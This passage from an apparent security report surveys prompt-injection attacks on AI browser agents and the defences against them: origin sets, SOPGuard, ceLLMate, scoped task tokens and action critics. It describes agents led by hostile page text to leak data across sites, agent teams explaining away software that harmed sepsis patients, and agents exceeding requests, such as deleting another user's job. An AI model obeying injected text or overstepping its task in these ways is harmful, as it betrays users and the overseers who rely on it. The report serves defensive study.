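The products in the last row are safer mostly because they do less. For example, Firefox AI Mode sends the model only the text of the outer page, and only when the user clicks a button to summarise the page.

The researchers demonstrated a theft on Atlas in agent mode. The user asked for a summary of a page that had another site's page embedded in it. Text from the attacker led the agent to include the other site's content in the summary and enter it into a form that went to the attacker. The attack worked whether the attacker controlled the outer page or the embedded one. The second case is more realistic, because many sensitive sites refuse to load inside another page, whereas advertisements are commonly embedded.

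Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the preconditions for the same theft. The researchers found no injected text that worked on those three, but they didn't try to develop sophisticated attacks. The same access would also let an attacker submit forms on another site in the user's name. Claude for Chrome and a logged-in Atlas agent could read passwords that the page displayed as dots.

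Several agents also mixed information from different sites in their saved chats, which is a problem even without an injection. If a user once visited a fake bank site, the agent might later give that site's phone number when the user asks for the real bank's.

### Vendors' responses and later tests

Roesner and Kohlbrenner gave all vendors more than 60 days' notice. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful responses, while Anthropic and Firefox did not reply. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include an end-to-end prompt injection attack. Perplexity had not replied when the paper came out, but a later University of Washington article lists it as having declined too.

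OpenAI's objection has some basis, because the study mainly examined what an injected instruction could reach if it succeeded, and in its basic injection test the user told the agent to follow the page. The benchmark in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) fills much of this gap. Agents handled private information on one site and then did an ordinary task on a second site where the researchers had planted hostile text, and the user never asked them to obey the second site.

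In the published results, Atlas copied the targeted information to the second site in 99 of 150 runs, and Comet did so in roughly 61% to 67%, depending on the model. When the attacker owned the whole second page, such as an online questionnaire, Atlas leaked the information in 29 of 30 runs. The pages were imitations of real sites. The researchers ran each pairing of sites only three times, so the results for individual pairings mean little, but the overall rate is still far too high for a browser with access to someone's bank account.

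Leaks also happened without an attacker. The researchers asked BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, to summarize a page with another site embedded in it and write the summary into a text box on the outer page. The embedded site's data ended up in the text box every time. The researchers saw no such leaks when the agent visited the two sites separately and neither contained hostile text.

The products have changed since the Washington tests, and some changes have made them less cautious. Edge's assistant refused to act on pages at the time, but by September another research group had taken control of an agent in Edge. According to Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet*, the security company Zenity showed in August 2026 that ordinary emails, calendar invitations or links could make five agentic browsers act against their users: Atlas, Comet, and the agents in Chrome and Edge, including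 Claude's.

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends extending the same-origin policy to AI agents. A strict version would prevent much of what people want from an agent, since even a simple errand can involve two sites, so the browser needs a way to allow the sites a task requires and block the rest.

### Agent Origin Sets

Chrome's version of this is Agent Origin Sets, which Parker described in December 2025. When the planner proposes the origins it wants to use, a gating function decides which of them are relevant to the user's task. Chrome keeps the approved origins in two sets for each session:

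- The model may receive content from read-only origins.
- The agent may also click and type on read-writable origins.

The browser can enforce this by never sending the model anything from an origin outside the sets. For example, if a page contains an advertisement in a frame from an unlisted origin, the browser shows the frame to the user but doesn't send its contents to the model.

The gating function never receives web content, so a page can't influence it directly. But a page can still influence the planner to propose an unrelated site, which the gating function then has to filter out based on the task alone. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that it is unclear how Chrome determines relevance, or how well that decision resists malicious input.

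Chrome also uses a variant of the User Alignment Critic, a model that vets the agent's actions, to check whether a new origin is relevant before the agent opens it. The same check applies when a page tries to redirect the browser to a new origin. Ordinary software checks any web address the agent's model writes and allows only known, public ones, much like OpenAI's link check. The agent can still reach a personal page, such as a shopping cart, by clicking the site's own link to it.

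### A recipe and a grocery cart

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a lasagne recipe on a particular site and put the ingredients in their cart at an online grocer, where they are logged in. Under the full design, the task would go roughly like this:

1. The planner proposes the two sites. The gating function makes the recipe site read-only and the grocer read-writable.
2. The agent opens the recipe. Chrome withholds the advertising frames, but the readers' comments belong to the recipe site itself, so the model receives them.
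3. One comment contains instructions that lead the planner to propose opening the user's webmail. The gating function refuses, since the task has nothing to do with email.
4. The agent goes to the grocer, searches for each ingredient and fills the cart. Along the way, it sees the user's delivery address.
5. The same comment has also led the planner to try to take this address back to the recipe site. The agent can't type there, and it can't open a recipe-site link with the address written into it, because that link isn't a known public one.

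The comment could still lead the agent to add twelve bottles of truffle oil to the cart or change the delivery address on the grocer's site, because the agent can write to that origin and origin sets don't distinguish between actions on the same site. Masking the comments, as in the previous section, would keep the instructions from the planner. Chrome separately tries to get the user's confirmation before a purchase.

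The read-only set may also be hard to maintain. Many recipe sites display a cookie banner or hide the ingredients until someone clicks a button, and Parker counts clicking as writing. If the gating function therefore makes the recipe site writable, the delivery address could leak through a comment form on the site, and step 5 no longer protects it. Distinguishing harmless clicks from clicks that submit something would help, but the browser would need to know what each click does.

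### What Chrome enforces today

Parker says that the first release tracked only the read-writable set, and that Google wanted to see how real tasks went before tuning the rest of the design. This is consistent with the Washington researchers' finding, soon afterwards, that Chrome's agent could read frames from other sites. At that point, Chrome could not be relied on to hide the advertisements in step 2.

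In the most recent public account, *Future Mode Part 2* (August 2026), Berschadski says that Chrome limits an agent to the origins relevant to its task and prevents a compromised agent from acting arbitrarily on unrelated logged-in sites. The post doesn't mention a separate limit on reading, so a company assessing Chrome should count on the limit for actions but test for itself whether the agent can read frames from unlisted origins.

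For companies, Google's *Gemini in Chrome* lists three administrator settings for auto browse, the feature that lets Gemini carry out tasks in Chrome. `GeminiActOnWebSettings` controls the feature generally, while `GeminiActOnWebAllowedForURLs` and `GeminiActOnWebBlockedForURLs` allow and block particular addresses. For the invoice agent, an administrator might allow the purchasing system and a few vendor sites and block everything else. A fixed list is less flexible than a gating function, but no model has to judge relevance and the administrator can inspect the list in advance.

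Berschadski adds that the paid version of Chrome Enterprise can apply a company's data-loss rules to agents, for example to stop financial data from reaching a public chatbot. An agent also has no more access than the employee it works for, but this is a weak limit by itself because an employee's access usually far exceeds what any one task needs.

Google's help page on auto browse settings says the feature isn't available to managed users, but a Google announcement says eligible Workspace users in the United States have it. The help page is probably out of date, so administrators who assumed the feature was off should check.

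### Asking before data crosses between sites

A browser can track which site data came from instead of deciding in advance which sites a task needs. Wang and colleagues built SOPGuard, which applies the information-flow control described in the previous section, using origins as labels. If the agent tries to enter data from one origin into a page from another, SOPGuard stops and asks the user.

The researchers added SOPGuard to BrowserOS, and the share of runs with a cross-site leak fell to zero. The agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before, and tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer. This result depends on the user, though, because SOPGuard allows a cross-site transfer if the user approves it.

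Users might have to approve a lot of transfers. In the grocery task, typing "ricotta" into the grocer's search box sends data from the recipe site to another origin, so SOPGuard would ask the user for approval. It would also treat `example.com` and `www.example.com` as different origins, as the same-origin policy does. Someone who has approved several ingredients in a row may well approve the delivery address too. Agent Origin Sets would let all the ingredients through without asking the user, but they wouldn't detect it if the agent also typed private information from the recipe site into the grocer's page.

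The two designs could work together. A browser could allow the transfers that the task obviously needs, such as ingredients going from the recipe to the grocer, and ask the user only about the others. It would need a policy describing the expected transfers, which brings back the problem of translating a user's request into rules.

### ceLLMate: checking requests instead of clicks

Neither origin sets nor SOPGuard can let an agent fill a cart while stopping it from changing the delivery address on the same site. Rules about clicks are limited by the semantic gap described earlier, and Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) found in *CELLMATE* that rules about the agent's tools are also easy to get around. When they prohibited an agent from navigating directly to a site, it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

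Their system, ceLLMate, instead checks HTTP requests, the messages a browser sends to a website's server. If a click places an order or deletes a project, the browser normally has to send the server a request. Unlike the click, the request has a fairly stable meaning. On GitLab, for example, one request always adds a new SSH key, which is a login credential for a developer's account, no matter which button the agent pressed or what the page led it to believe the button would do.

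Software still needs to know what each request means, so ceLLMate relies on what Meng and colleagues call an agent sitemap. This is a file, normally supplied by the website, that matches requests to named actions such as "view cart" and "place order". The site or another trusted party also writes a set of ready-made policies for those actions. ceLLMate then handles a task as follows:

1. A model reads the user's request and names the sites that the task needs.
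2. For each site, it chooses the smallest set of policies that will allow the task, and fills in any values, such as a spending limit.
3. The user reviews the policies and can change them.
4. ceLLMate intercepts every request from the agent's browser session and blocks those that the policies don't allow.

The model never receives web content while choosing policies. In the grocery task, ceLLMate could allow the agent to view products and update the cart, but not to place an order or change the address. The hostile comment could still make the agent fill the cart with truffle oil, but the agent couldn't send it to a stranger.

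Some policies depend on information that isn't in the request. An Amazon order request doesn't include the total, so ceLLMate reads the total from the checkout page beforehand and stores it. If the cart has just changed, that total may be out of date, so ceLLMate slows the agent down until the page has updated. A $50 limit would also allow two $49 orders, which is the same weakness as the invoice agent's payment limit. ceLLMate can prevent this by counting requests and allowing only one order.

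### How well ceLLMate works

Meng and colleagues tested policy selection with three models on 209 tasks for shopping, travel and code-hosting sites. Each model chose exactly the right policies for more than 94% of the tasks in every category. The models were less reliable when they also had to supply values, getting both the policies and the values right on 26 to 31 of the 32 shopping tasks that required this.

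Some of the mistakes would be easy for a user to miss. In one task, the user wants to add a sofa under $300 to a wishlist, but the model chose a policy for adding items under a price limit to the shopping cart. In other cases, the model allowed more than the task needed or left out a required action. The tasks also had to name the website. ceLLMate rejects "purchase a coffee maker" and grants no access because the user hasn't said where to buy it.

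The researchers tested ceLLMate's security on the GitLab part of the WASP benchmark. The user's tasks were to comment on an issue and to upvote one, so the policies allowed the agent to read and write issues. To imitate an agent completely under an attacker's control, the researchers wrote 12 scripts that directly carried out the benchmark's GitLab attacks, such as deleting a project or adding the attacker's SSH key. ceLLMate blocked all 12.

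Scripts are a more demanding test of enforcement than fixed attack texts, but every attack needed an action that the policies excluded. ceLLMate doesn't check the content of allowed comments, so a hijacked agent could still post a secret in a comment on the issue. The researchers left out WASP's Reddit attacks because the harm there comes from the content of ordinary comments.

ceLLMate adds a modest delay. A series of 11 page visits took 13.93 seconds without it and 14.94 seconds with it, using a map of 100 requests, an increase of 7.25%. With a map of 300 requests, the increase was 15%. Most users wouldn't notice, because agents usually spend much longer waiting for the model.

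Making the maps is the larger burden. The researchers wrote one by hand for 51 GitLab operations, and someone has to update a map whenever the site changes in a relevant way. If a map omits an action or describes it incorrectly, that action has only the protection the browser and model already provide. ceLLMate also doesn't check what passes over WebSockets, the continuous connections many sites use for live updates.

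Meng and colleagues expect sites to supply maps because they already publish similar security files and want to protect their customers. That seems plausible for a bank or a code-hosting service, but less so for a company that profits from renewals. For the invoice agent, the employer could identify the renewal request on the document-signing site and block it, adding the separate restriction that a rule on the payment tool couldn't provide. Identifying the request is still less work than building an interface for Baya, because ceLLMate only has to recognise the site's requests and the agent keeps using the page as before.

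### Separate profiles, logged-out agents and site permissions

Users can reduce an agent's reach without waiting for any of these systems by running it in a separate browser profile, which has its own cookies, logins and extensions. If that profile is logged in only to the grocer, the agent has no email session to misuse, even if an attacker controls the agent completely. This is the simplest way to remove most of the ambient authority a browser agent inherits.

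The protection depends on what the profile contains. A Google setting lets administrators require employees to use a separate profile for their work account. This helps keep a work agent away from personal accounts, but the work profile may still combine email, payroll and customer records. One version of the setting also lets employees import existing browsing data, which can weaken the separation. A dedicated profile for the invoice agent, with access only to the systems it needs, would be much safer than the employee's usual work profile.

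An agent can also browse without any logins. Atlas's agent mode worked this way in the Roesner and Kohlbrenner tests until the researchers switched it to a logged-in state. While logged out, the agent could compare grocery prices but couldn't use a saved cart. It could still leak anything the user had typed into the request. The logged-in state is a persistent setting, so a user who turns it on for one task may leave it on for the next.

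Per-site permissions are more flexible. Brave, Chrome and Claude for Chrome required the user's permission before the agent could use several tabs at once. Anthropic also blocks Claude for Chrome from some sensitive sites, such as banks. But permission for a site usually covers everything the agent can do there, and users may grant it out of habit. Claude for Chrome also has a broader setting, labeled high risk in the product, that lets it take most actions on the internet.

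Claude for Chrome is an extension, whereas browser vendors built the other six agents into their browsers. It has permission to access content on every domain, and in the Washington tests it could run its own code inside pages and embedded frames. Roesner and Kohlbrenner used this to demonstrate how an agent could act on another site, although they gave the instruction themselves instead of injecting it. Their project page warns users about Claude for Chrome in particular.

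Agents that run as browser extensions are now common. According to *open sesame*, the Claude extension has passed seven million downloads, and OpenAI released a Chrome extension for its coding agent Codex in May 2026. Both work inside the user's logged-in sessions. Extensions are convenient because users don't have to change browsers, but a company that installs one should include the extension's permissions when assessing how much damage the agent could do.

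### Other extensions in the same browser

Limits on which websites an agent can use don't cover other software inside the browser. In September 2026, the security company Forever Security described BragJack, a way for one extension to take over the AI assistants in five products. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) explains that each assistant has a browser component that accepts commands only from a trusted vendor page. The hostile extension altered that page and sent commands through it. It needed only two common permissions, one of which ad blockers also use.

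The researchers could control the agent in Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. They couldn't control the agent in Chrome itself, but they could read files on the computer and switch on the camera and microphone. Google fixed the Chrome flaw in January, and Microsoft fixed the Edge flaw in July. The findings for the other three products come from Forever Security's own account. The researchers found no attacks in the wild, and the attacks work only if the user has already installed the hostile extension.

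Such an extension is a realistic possibility. TechSpot's *Popular Chrome extensions were quietly weaponized to steal crypto from 80,000 users* (2026) describes 19 malicious extensions for Chrome and Edge. Microsoft has seen agentic browsers download malicious look-alikes of AI extensions without the user's explicit approval, so an agent may install the software that later attacks it. CyberScoop reported a separate case in May 2026, in which any other extension, even one with no special permissions, could pass hidden instructions to Claude's Chrome extension.

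Meng and colleagues assume that no malicious extension is interfering with requests, because ceLLMate is itself an extension. They remark that a user with a malicious extension has worse problems than prompt injection. This is partly true, since an extension that can change every page can steal from a bank's page without an agent's help. But BragJack used the agent to give the extension abilities it would not otherwise have had, such as reading local files.

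Building checks like ceLLMate's into the browser would remove the need to trust other extensions not to interfere with its traffic. Until then, administrators can restrict which extensions employees install, and users can run the agent in a browser profile with no other extensions. The designs in this section protect against different threats, so a careful deployment would combine several.

### What each design blocks and misses

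| Design | What it blocks | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Origin Sets, full design | Reading or acting on sites unrelated to the task | Harmful actions on an approved site, and mistakes about which sites are relevant |
| Chrome's check on model-written addresses | Private data hidden in a new web address | Data the agent types into a form |
| SOPGuard | Unapproved copying of data from one site to another | Harmful actions that copy nothing across sites, and transfers the user approves carelessly |
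| ceLLMate | Requests outside the task's policies, even from a fully hijacked agent | Harmful content in allowed requests, WebSocket traffic, and actions missing from the site's map |
| Separate profile | Use of accounts and extensions kept in other profiles | Data moving between accounts in the same profile |
| Logged-out browsing | Use of the user's accounts | Leaks of whatever the user typed into the request |
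| Per-site permissions | Access to sites the user or administrator hasn't allowed | Misuse of an allowed site, and permissions granted out of habit |

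## Giving the agent an identity and permissions for one task

A separate browser profile limits which accounts an agent can reach, but inside each account the agent still looks like the employee who logged in. Suppose Omar works in customer support at an online furniture shop and lets an agent use his login to issue a refund. The payment system receives a request from Omar's account, but the request doesn't show whether Omar clicked the button or the agent did, or whether the agent had just read a hostile message from a customer.

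Omar's login also lets the agent refund any order and look up any customer, when the task requires only one refund. Enterprise Security Tech, covering guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, describes how compromised agents with excessive permissions can approve payments or modify contracts and still look legitimate in the audit logs. The guidance recommends treating every agent as a distinct identity with narrow privileges.

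Giving the agent an API key, which is a long password for software, doesn't solve the problem. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), calls static API keys an "antipattern" for agents. Such a key works for anyone who copies it, doesn't identify who is using it, and usually stays valid for a long time.

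### What an access request has to establish

A system that receives a request from an agent needs to check which running agent sent it, whom the agent is acting for, which task it is working on, and what that task permits. If the refund agent contacts the payment system with a genuine credential and Omar's name, but Omar hasn't asked for anything, the request identifies the agent and the person correctly, but no task authorizes it. OpenAI's enterprise guide also distinguishes a credential for the running agent from authority for a task.

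A request should identify the running copy of the agent that sent it, not just the product, because a company may run fifty copies and need to shut off one. Kasselman and colleagues give each agent a single identifier and a short-lived credential tied to a cryptographic key. The agent proves its identity by signing with the key, so someone who knows only the identifier can't impersonate it. Before issuing the credential, the company can check the agent's environment, for example whether anyone has altered its software.

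### One refund across three systems

OAuth is the usual way to grant limited access. It is the framework behind the screens where you choose whether an app may see your calendar. An authorisation server issues an access token, and the system that holds the data checks the token before it responds.

Omar tells the agent to refund order 7713 if the customer has sent the lamp back. The agent needs the shop's returns database, its order system, and a payment provider that another company runs. Combining OpenAI's task tokens with the OAuth methods in the IETF draft, the task could go like this (the figures are invented):

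1. Omar signs in, and the harness presents the agent's own credential. The shop's authorisation server issues a task token tied to Omar, to this copy of the agent and to the refund of order 7713. It lasts fifteen minutes.
2. The harness exchanges the task token for an access token that can only read the return record for that order. The returns database checks the token and reports that the lamp has arrived.
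3. The harness makes another exchange for the order system and learns that the customer paid $58. The first access token wouldn't work here, because it names the returns database as its only recipient.
4. The payment provider has its own authorisation server. The shop's server looks up the price itself and gives the harness a signed grant for one refund of at most $58. The harness presents this grant to the provider's server and receives an access token that lasts five minutes.
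5. The provider checks the token, confirms from its own records that nobody has refunded the order, and returns the money to the original card.
6. The task ends. The remaining tokens expire within minutes, and the harness can't obtain new ones for this task.

The provider may need several internal services to make the refund. If they pass around the same access token, someone who finds it in a log file might use it to start another refund. Kasselman and colleagues recommend exchanging the access token for a transaction token, which is tied to one transaction and its details, so changing the amount makes the token invalid.

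The harness holds all these tokens, and the draft forbids giving them to the model. Injected text therefore can't get the model to reveal a token, but it can still get the model to propose a refund, which the harness would then carry out with a valid token. This is the confused deputy problem again, except that the harness can now refund only order 7713.

If the refund needs Omar's approval, a click in the agent's own window shouldn't be enough, because a faulty or compromised harness could falsely report that he had agreed. Kasselman and colleagues require the authorisation server to turn the approval into a grant, for example after Omar confirms the request on his phone. They add that the existing protocol for such confirmations doesn't fit well when the need for one arises halfway through a task.

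### What a server can verify about the purpose

The payment provider can check some of the token's contents but has to trust the shop for the rest.

| Field | Example | What the provider can check | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| `client_id` | Refund agent, copy 12 | The sender holds the agent's key | Nobody has compromised the agent |
| `sub` | Omar | The issuer named Omar | Omar asked for this |
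| `aud` | Payment provider | The token is for this provider | Nothing more |
| `scope` | Make a refund | The request is for a refund | The task calls for a refund |
| Extra field for the task | Order 7713, at most $58 | The payment exists, the amount fits, and nobody has refunded it | The lamp came back |

The first four are common fields in OAuth tokens, and none of them records a purpose. The `scope` field comes closest, but it usually names a type of action, such as making refunds, without the reason for it. The shop has to put the purpose in an extra field and agree on its meaning with whoever runs each system that reads it.

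The format of that field determines what the provider can check. If it contains the sentence "refund for a returned lamp", the provider can do little more than verify that the shop's server signed the sentence and that nobody has changed it since. If it contains an order number and a maximum amount, the provider can also compare both with its own records and refuse a request that doesn't match.

A valid signature doesn't show that the purpose is right. Kasselman and colleagues call the agent's task its "mission" and note that people usually express it in ordinary language. Their draft leaves out how to translate the mission into permissions, so a model can still misread Omar's request, and the server would then sign the wrong purpose.

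Tran and colleagues want a trusted policy authority to issue permissions that each specify the destination, the type of data and the purpose. If the agent wrote the purpose itself after reading a customer's message, the customer could influence what the token permits. Tran and colleagues consider it an open question how detailed such permissions should be when they protect private information.

In the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, the user signs a payment mandate that states what the agent may buy. The mandate can cover a specific cart and price or, if the user will be away, conditions such as a product type and a spending limit. The seller and the payment company can then check the purchase against those terms. A spending limit, signed or not, doesn't stop a hostile review from steering the agent to a poor product within the budget.

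### Websites that accept only a login

All of this requires systems that accept tokens. A browser agent often works on websites that identify users by a session cookie, and if the agent uses Omar's cookie, the site records the agent's actions as Omar's. The cookie has no field for the agent or the task, and the shop can't add one on a site it doesn't run.

The shop can sometimes create a separate account for the agent on such a site and give it a limited role. The site's records then distinguish the agent's actions from Omar's, and an administrator can disable the agent's account without locking Omar out. But the account has the same permissions for every task and keeps them after each task ends. This is another reason to use a typed interface for payments and other consequential actions where one exists, and to add request-level rules like ceLLMate's where none does.

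### How settled the standards are

Token exchange has been an IETF standard since 2020. The standard defines how software swaps one token for another, but each authorisation server decides what the new token permits, so a company can follow the standard and still issue tokens that are much too broad.

The guidance for agents is less settled. Kasselman and colleagues define no new protocol and mainly explain how to combine existing ones. OpenAI's guide, published in August 2026, cites their text as an individual draft, but the IETF's status page shows that its workload identity working group has since adopted the draft and replaced it with `draft-ietf-wimse-aims`. Adoption means the group is working on the text, which may still change considerably. One of the draft's authors works at OpenAI, so its similarities to OpenAI's guide are weaker evidence of industry-wide agreement than they might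 seem. The draft also cites AP2, which is an industry protocol and not an IETF standard.

In the United States, NIST launched its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) in February. It supports industry-led standards, open protocols and research on agent identity, and its guidelines will be voluntary. That month, the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards apply to agents. It was open for comments until April 2. In a later blog post based partly on those comments, NIST warned that many of the identity problems in agent systems are ones organisations have struggled with for decades. Booth (2026) continued the series in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

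Commenters responding to a separate government request also widely agreed that established security principles still apply to agents but need adapting, according to *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026).

NIST is further along in its work on tokens in general, and in September it finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026). *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) explains that the guidelines tell US agencies and cloud providers how to issue, verify and revoke tokens securely. Companies can therefore build the refund example from existing parts, but they have to design the purpose field themselves.

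### Passing work to another agent

Suppose the refund agent asks a second agent to examine the customer's photos of the lamp. If it forwards its own token, the second agent can make refunds too. The harness should instead request a new token that allows the second agent to read those photos and nothing else.

As with Progent's unapproved policy updates, authority should only shrink when one agent delegates work to another. The new token should also expire no later than the one it came from. The authorisation server has to enforce both limits when it issues the token, because hostile text may have influenced either agent.

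With token exchange, the new token can identify Omar as the person behind the request and the second agent as the one acting, and it can list any earlier agents. Under the standard, the receiving system bases its decision only on the person and the current agent. The list of earlier agents helps an investigator but doesn't limit what the current agent can do.

Limiting each agent's permissions doesn't prevent agents from combining them. One agent might be able to read customer records and another to email couriers. Neither can leak a record alone, but together they can if the first can message the second. OpenAI recommends reviewing capabilities in combination for this reason. The labels described in the section on information-flow control could catch the leak, provided they stay attached to the messages between agents.

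Narrow tokens don't prevent outcome manipulation either, since text in a photo could still lead the second agent to report damage that isn't there.

### When no agent checks the whole result

Dividing a task among agents can leave nobody responsible for the outcome, even if every agent stays within its permissions. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 tasks and found that teams could achieve more than single agents but behave less ethically. A later study, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026), looked for the cause.

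In the main experiment, agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. It couldn't meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a project manager divided the work among eight coding agents that had no direct contact with one another.

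On average, software built by teams of Mythos Preview agents, the most capable model tested, detected sepsis at a rate about 59 percentage points lower than software built by a single Mythos Preview agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and five points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's capability or from how a single agent behaves.

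Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tested the complete system less often. When they did find that it would harm patients, they were less likely to fix the problem and more likely to explain it away or treat it as someone else's job. In a sense, they were following instructions, because each had been told to complete one part.

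The researchers tried several remedies. The table shows how many more sepsis cases the software caught than the ordinary team's software did, in percentage points across all five models. The last column shows how much of that gain the researchers could explain by whether any agent tested the system, found harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain over ordinary team | Share explained by testing, finding and fixing |
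|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Safety document and safety lead | 31.8 | 62% |

The safety document was a specification for the whole system, which the project manager wrote and shared with every coder before dividing up the work. On its own, it didn't make agents test the system or discover harm more often, but Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made each agent more cautious about its own part. The safety lead was a coder explicitly responsible for the finished system, and adding this role restored much of the testing and fixing. Only the document and the lead together reliably brought every model back to the range of a single agent on the sepsis task.

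The evidence is weaker for the explanation than for the effect. A Claude model judged from the transcripts which agents had tested or fixed something, and a correlation between these behaviours and the results doesn't prove that one caused the other. On the recommender task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. All the models were from Anthropic's Claude family, and none of the teams faced an attacker.

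The remedy also conflicts with least privilege, because the safety lead could change any file in the project. A company might prefer a lead that can read everything but only send work back for correction. In the closest arrangements in the study, reviewers checked each part for safety or coders reported concerns to the manager, but these didn't reliably help. Nobody tested a lead that could read everything and stop the final release, though that seems the most natural compromise for the refund agents.

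### Tool connections that gain new powers

Agents often reach business systems through connectors, many of which use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and tools. People can easily confuse approving a connector with approving everything it can do. The shop might approve a connector to the returns database because it only reads records. If an update later adds an action that closes a return, the agent can change records it was only supposed to read.

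OpenAI recommends keeping a registry of approved capabilities that records each one's owner, its expected effect and the agents allowed to use it. A gateway between the agents and their tools then blocks anything that isn't registered. This stops the new action only if the registry lists individual actions. If it lists only "returns connector", the gateway will let the agent close returns as soon as the update arrives.

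The gateway should also detect changes to existing actions. A "send report" action that used to send only to staff might gain a field for an outside address. OpenAI advises blocking such additions until the owner has reviewed them, and showing the reviewer the proposed effect and destination along with the connector's name.

Narrow tokens provide a second barrier. If the agent's token permits only reading, the returns database will refuse to close a return even if the connector offers that action. But some connectors have their own credentials for the system behind them, and if those permit writing, the database will accept the request. Kasselman and colleagues want a connector to exchange the agent's token for a new one for the database, so that Omar's identity and the task's limits stay attached to the request. They advise against forwarding the original token because that makes it easier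 to steal.

A registry can't detect a connector that keeps the same description but starts behaving differently. The shop has to trust whoever maintains the connector or enforce the limit in the database itself.

### Why stopping a task can leave a token valid

Suppose the harness obtains the refund token at 10:01, and the token expires at 10:06. At 10:02, Omar learns that the customer returned a different lamp, and he stops the task. The agent shuts down, but the token may work for another four minutes. If another service already has it, that service can still make the refund.

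Many access tokens are self-contained, so a payment provider can check a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the server that issued it. This is fast and works when the issuer is offline, but the provider doesn't find out if someone cancels the token and can keep accepting it until it expires. OpenAI therefore treats stopping an agent and revoking its authority as separate operations. Revocation also doesn't stop work that is already under way.

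The provider can instead check the token with the issuer on every request, which OAuth calls introspection. A cancelled token then fails the next time anyone uses it, but each check adds a network request and makes the provider depend on the issuer. Kasselman and colleagues also describe a system in which the issuer notifies other systems when a session has ended or a risk has increased. Those systems must then stop relying on saved tokens and earlier decisions. This works only for systems that have signed up for the notifications.

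Short lifetimes limit the damage when revocation fails, but an agent with permission to refund any order might still make hundreds of refunds in four minutes. The token from the example limits it to one refund of $58. Tying the token to the agent's key also helps, since a stolen copy becomes useless once the running agent and its key are gone.

Tokens that other services obtained through an exchange are harder to cancel. They have their own expiry times, and in the refund example the payment provider's server issued one of them, so the shop can't revoke it directly. OpenAI advises companies to verify that the access they already issued and the work they already delegated have stopped. The shop could test this by cancelling a practice task halfway through and then trying every token the task produced. If the agent used a logged-in website, the test should include the browser session, which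 may stay open after the agent stops.

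## Checking each action and deciding when to ask a person

If a customer uses a message to convince Omar's refund agent that the lamp was returned when it wasn't, the agent can still issue the refund with a valid token. A system therefore also needs to check each action as the agent proposes it. Its designer has to decide where to place the check, what information to give it and when it should involve a person.

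### Where a check can sit

| Location | What the check can use | How an action can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's instructions | The request and everything the agent has read | Injected text overrides the instructions, or the model misreads them |
| The tool call | The tool's name and inputs, and the user's request | The agent gets the same result through another tool or a website |
| The network | The destination and contents of each request | The request travels over a connection nobody monitors |
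| The affected system | Its own records and every attempt to change them | The system has a flaw, or another system can produce the same effect |

OpenAI advises companies to place controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. If only the payment tool enforces the invoice agent's $5,000 limit, the agent can still exceed it by paying by card on a vendor's website. If the bank enforces the limit on the card and the account, the limit applies to both payment routes and any others the company forgot about.

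However, the bank knows very little about the task. It can refuse a $6,000 payment, but it can't tell that a $1,200 renewal goes beyond a request to pay approved invoices. A check at the tool call can compare the payment with the request, but the agent has more ways around it, so most systems that handle money need both checks.

### What a fixed rule can't catch

A fixed rule gives the same result every time, so it can guarantee a limit as long as every relevant action is checked against it and the facts it uses are correct. It can't stop an inappropriate action that falls within the limit. Several participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, described agents that did more than expected while staying inside the workspace the participants had opened to them.

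Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a typical case in which a user said "cancel my job" and the agent searched the jobs on a shared computing cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A rule that lets the agent cancel jobs would allow this, but a model checking the action can detect that the user never named that job and that it might belong to someone else.

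Auto mode replaces most approval prompts in Anthropic's coding agent. Fixed rules approve actions that can't do much harm, such as reading files, and a model judges the rest. In tests, the model wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For instance, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the model treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

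The miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be quite different. But it is clearly too high for actions that must never happen, so those actions also need a fixed rule.

### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

Chrome's User Alignment Critic is a separate Gemini model that reviews each action after the planner has chosen it. Parker says it receives only metadata about the proposed action and decides whether the action serves the user's goal. Google keeps page text away from it so that hostile text that misleads the planner can't directly mislead the critic too. Parker says the critic sees no "unfiltered" web content, so filtered fragments, such as a button's label, might still reach it.

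In the grocery example, Agent Origin Sets couldn't stop a comment on the recipe site from getting the agent to change the delivery address. The critic might handle it like this:

1. The planner, having read the comment, proposes typing a new address into the grocer's account page.
2. The critic compares this with the request to put lasagne ingredients in a cart, and vetoes it.
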